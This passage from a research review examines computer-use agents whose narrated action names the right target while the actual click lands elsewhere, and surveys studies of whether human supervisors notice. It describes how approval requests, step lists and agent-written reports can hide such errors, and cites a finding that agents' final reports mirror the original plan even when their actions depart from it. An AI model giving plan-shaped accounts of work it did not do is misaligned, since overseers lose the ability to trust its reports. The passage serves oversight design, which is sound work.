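Reviewing an action before the click gives the page more time to change after the screenshot. In a timing test on 20 web tasks, HiViG's review of actions raised the average step time from 8.2 to 15.2 seconds, and the full system took 17.4. Ma and colleagues' method runs after the click, so it avoids that problem. It lengthened each step by 31% on OSWorld-Verified and 18% on the Windows tasks, but whole tasks took only 16% and 13% longer because agents needed fewer steps.

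One way to limit both drawbacks is to reserve slow checks for clicks that are hard to undo, such as those that send, delete, pay or submit. DeAction does something similar, with a brief first review that passes clearly suitable actions and a longer analysis for the rest. To catch mismatches, though, the harness should decide which clicks need the slow check from the element under the click point, not from the agent's narration. If it used the narration, a click on Delete that the agent had described as "open the menu" would skip the slow check.

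## Whether supervising people can see the mismatch

When no program stops a misplaced click, a person supervising the agent may still notice it. The supervisor can look before the click, during it, or after the task. Each time, the interface mainly shows the agent's words, and in a mismatch the agent has named the right target. Whether the supervisor notices the error therefore depends on what else the interface shows.

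### What supervisors see before, during and after a click

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface that lets users supervise a computer-use agent before, during and after it acts. The agent pauses for the user's approval before an action that can't be undone. While it works, one panel describes each action in text and another shows the live browser. Afterwards, the user can read the list of steps and a summary with the final answer, and open the screenshot linked to a step.

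*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar layout in two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, which both placed text beside a live view of the screen. Operator also asked for confirmation before it placed an order or sent an email.

The table shows what such an interface would reveal in the earlier example, where the agent writes "click Submit" but clicks Cancel at (884, 712).

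| Moment | What the supervisor sees | Evidence of the click on Cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Approval request | "Click Submit", perhaps with a reason | None, unless the request also shows the point |
| Live view | The form, then the list of claims | The pointer over Cancel for an instant, if the view includes the pointer |
| Step list | "Clicked Submit", with a linked screenshot | Perhaps a claim missing from the list |

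Neither description mentions a mark at the click point. In the first Magentic-UI study, five of the 12 participants asked for elements to be highlighted or annotated on the screenshots, which suggests that the interface did not do this.

According to developers' documentation, whether a supervisor can see the mismatch depends largely on whoever builds the harness. Microsoft's Playwright tool has one field for the description used to get permission and another for the element the browser acts on. Anthropic's tool passes the coordinates to the harness, so the user sees the click point only if the developer chooses to display it. Commercial products change often, so we can't tell from the 2025 descriptions whether current versions mark the click point.

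General advice on supervision may not fill this gap. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends plan previews, confirmation of risky steps, a way to interrupt the agent, and explanations of its actions. These explanations cover why the system considers a step appropriate. They may not reveal that a click missed Submit, because the reason for the step is sound and only the location is wrong.

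### Approving the sentence but not the point

Suppose the harness displays "The agent wants to click Submit. Allow?" The supervisor checks the form, finds it complete and agrees. That answers the question correctly, because the task requires submitting the form. But the approval allows a click at (884, 712), whether or not the Submit button is there.

Adding the coordinates to the request would help very little. Few people could tell from the numbers that the point is on Cancel, since Submit begins only 16 pixels further right. With a two-model agent, there may not be any coordinates to show, because the harness may request approval for the planner's sentence before the grounding model has chosen where to click.

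Approval may also make the error harder to notice afterwards. Someone who has just approved "click Submit" expects the form to close, and it also closes if the agent clicks Cancel by mistake.

Dong and colleagues, who measured the execution gap in phone agents, claim that plausible reasoning can lead users to unknowingly authorise harmful actions, possibly causing financial losses. The claim is reasonable, but their study did not test it on users. People took part only as annotators who judged the agent's reasoning. They neither decided whether to allow an action nor compared the reasoning with the agent's click.

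Two papers offer indirect support. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite those interviews as evidence that developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked for approval stop paying close attention to the requests. Their position paper reviews other research and has no new data on how often people approve the wrong action.

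### Watching the text and the screen at once

Tang and colleagues studied live supervision on websites with dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they might not want, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Participants completed some tasks alone and supervised an agent on others. They could take over at any time, and the interface showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another.

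Eight participants said they switched between the panels and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Some participants relied only on the plan. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

Reading only the plan is the worst way to catch a mismatch, because the plan contains no error. Watching the screen helps only if the supervisor is looking at the right place when the click happens. The click is over in an instant, even though the agent may take several seconds to choose it.

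Supervision still helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, where participants were less likely to fall for the dark pattern than expected from the comparison without supervision. They often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, even when they had not identified the trick. The same caution could limit the harm from a misplaced click that opens an unfamiliar page. It would help less with Submit and Cancel, where the screen changes much as expected.

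Participants also became less aware of the rest of the page when supervising. They said they had not noticed a dark pattern 66% of the time when supervising and 59% of the time when working alone. Several said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. This narrow focus might help them notice mismatches if the display drew attention to the element under the click, but the study did not test such a display.

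These results are only indirect evidence about mismatches. The researchers tested deceptive pages, not clicks that missed a correctly named target, and relied on participants' own accounts of which actions they missed. The study therefore doesn't show how often supervisors overlook a misplaced click.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four strategies for supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategy affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct those actions once visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve intervention as much.

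Reviewing a plan can prevent an agent from choosing a bad course of action, but it can't prevent a misplaced click, because "submit the form" belongs in the plan wherever the click lands. Chen and colleagues also found that intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. A mismatch gives them little sign of this when the narration describes a routine step.

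### Errors that people missed in step lists

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI to run three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but many final results were still wrong.

| Task | Attempts completed | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
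| Add a pizza to a restaurant cart | 9 | 1 |
| Collect all tuna appetizer recipes from a site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare aquarium passes with daily tickets | 12 | 10 |

The single wrong result in the pizza task is the closest any of the three studies comes to a mismatch. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, although the cart visible on the screen contained only two. The paper does not explain why the third item was missing. A click may have missed the "add" button, or the agent may have recorded a step that it never carried out.

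Most of the other errors had nothing to do with clicking. In six of the aquarium attempts, for instance, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

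The described process looks just as reasonable when the agent's click doesn't match the target it named. The checklist might not expose the mismatch either, because the researchers followed the agent's account when they prepared the summaries. They ticked a requirement if the agent recorded meeting it, whether or not it had. With this method, "claim submitted" would be ticked if the agent reported submitting the claim but had actually clicked Cancel.

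In the third study, 12 new participants each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They used a version of the ordinary step list for four answers and a redesigned display, which linked a checklist to highlighted passages and screenshots, for the other four.

| Result | Step list | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
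| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The redesign made people faster, more confident and slightly more accurate, but it did not help them catch more errors. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected when they used the step list.

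The increase in confidence among people who were wrong is uncertain because it rests on only 11 judgements with each display. Its 95% interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. It is still a reason for caution when designing displays for misplaced clicks, because a tick or a highlighted screenshot can reassure a supervisor without revealing the error.

People who read only the agent's final report have even less information. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions with coding agents and found that the final report referred to about one action in 11. Reports also resembled the original plan more closely when the agent's actions departed further from it. The study did not cover computer-use agents, but if their reports are similar, they will omit most clicks and may present a planned submission as though it had happened.

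### Interactive evidence after the task

A person checking a finished task may do better with the actual pages than with a description of them. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that selects the pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them as working web pages, with filters and searches restored and the relevant parts highlighted in red. The paper compares this tool with an ordinary chat interface that provided source links. Both conditions included the full list of steps.

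Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, four of them wrong. For the answers they got right, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. Overall, they were right 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference of four answers out of 56 that was not statistically significant. When the answer they were checking was wrong, they gave a correct final answer 67.9% of the time with HANSEL and 60.7% without it.

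Confidence rose more clearly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. In interviews, some participants said or showed that they used the pages as a starting point for their own checks. Others mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected actions, without looking closely at whether they were correct. People who check this way would miss a mismatch, since "click Submit" is the expected action even if the click lands in the wrong place.

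The agents in the study clicked by specifying an element's number, so the tasks did not test whether people could spot a wrong screen coordinate. HANSEL filters out steps that did not contribute to the answer, including failed attempts. This saves time, but it could remove the screenshot where an agent pressed the wrong button and changed something unrelated to its answer.

### The missing test of misplaced clicks

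None of these user studies deliberately paired a sentence naming the right target with a misplaced click and counted how many supervisors noticed. They tested wrong answers, deceptive pages and problematic actions more generally. Their results suggest that people probably would miss many mismatches, but not what share they would miss.

The most direct evidence on whether people can see the mismatch comes from researchers who read recorded runs. *MatToolBench* (2026), a set of tasks in materials science software, includes a manual review of the model Doubao-seed-1-8's runs. The reviewers found cases where the agent gave a valid instruction, such as to click the "Display Modes" tab, but its coordinates landed on the wrong control. About 30% of the runs they inspected contained at least one grounding error, and the agent corrected itself in half of those cases. In one run, repeated misclicks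 had opened a long series of unwanted data grids by step 40.

People can therefore find mismatches when they are looking for errors and have the words, actions and screenshots. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which four volunteer researchers examined an agent's reasoning alongside its actions and the resulting screen changes. Ordinary supervision differs from both settings because reviewers of recorded runs can pause and go back, while a user may be doing other work and has no reason to suspect a particular step.

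Researchers could directly test whether supervisors notice the mismatch by showing them a series of correctly worded steps in which some clicks land on a neighbouring button. They could then vary the display and record how many misplaced clicks the supervisors stopped, how many correct clicks they stopped, and how long each decision took.

### Three ways to display the executed click

An interface could show the click itself in several ways. The table compares three of them for the click on Cancel.

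| Display | What the supervisor would see | Work for each click | Earliest moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click point marked on the screenshot | A mark on the word "Cancel" | Find the mark and identify what is under it | Before the click |
| Description from the element itself | "This click will press Cancel" | Read a few words | Before the click |
| Before-and-after images | The form, then the list of claims | Compare two screens | After the click |

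A marked screenshot works wherever the harness can capture an image, including drawings and remote desktops. Its main weakness is that it may be displayed too small to show which button was clicked. If the interface shrinks a 1920-pixel screen to a panel 640 pixels wide, the 10-pixel gap between Cancel and Submit becomes about 3 pixels, and a round mark 12 pixels across, centred on the click, would touch both buttons. An enlarged crop would make the error obvious, though the supervisor may also need the full screen to see where the crop belongs.

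Experience with HANSEL supports using marks, provided they are designed carefully. Ten of the 14 participants said highlights directed them to the relevant evidence. But six said the embedded pages were too small to read, partly because they used the tool through a video call, and one said red highlights were hard to see on a mostly red page.

A description of the element is quicker to read and fits inside an approval request. It must come from the element at the final click point, because a description written by the agent would repeat "Submit". *ConClick* found that most misses land on another element, so the description would often contain a different name. For the other misses, it could state that there is no control at that point. Missing and duplicate names would weaken this display, as they do an automatic comparison.

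The order of the information may matter too. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An interface could therefore show "This click will press Cancel" before the agent's reason, though nobody appears to have tested this for clicks.

Unlike the other two displays, before-and-after images show what the click did. They could reveal a button with a false label, or a click that another window intercepted. But like automatic checks of the next screenshot, they come too late to prevent harm and can be ambiguous. *A3* (2025), a test of phone agents, reports that a click at the wrong coordinates either leaves the screen unchanged or leads to a wrong state, and either result can look like the result of a correct click.

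Checking these images also takes the most attention. The 96 recorded tasks behind HANSEL averaged about 12 steps. Suppose a supervisor needs two seconds to read a description, four to inspect an enlarged mark and 10 to compare two screens. Checking every step would then take about 25 seconds with descriptions, 50 seconds with enlarged marks and two minutes with pairs of screens. The times per step are guesses, but HANSEL's participants spent close to two minutes checking a whole answer. Few users would spend that long on every task they delegate.

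A sensible compromise is to include the element's description and an enlarged crop with the click marked in every approval request, and to reserve the before-and-after images for steps that someone wants to investigate. The harness should request approval only for clicks that are hard to undo, so that supervisors keep reading the requests. After the supervisor approves, the harness also needs to look up the element again in case the page has changed.
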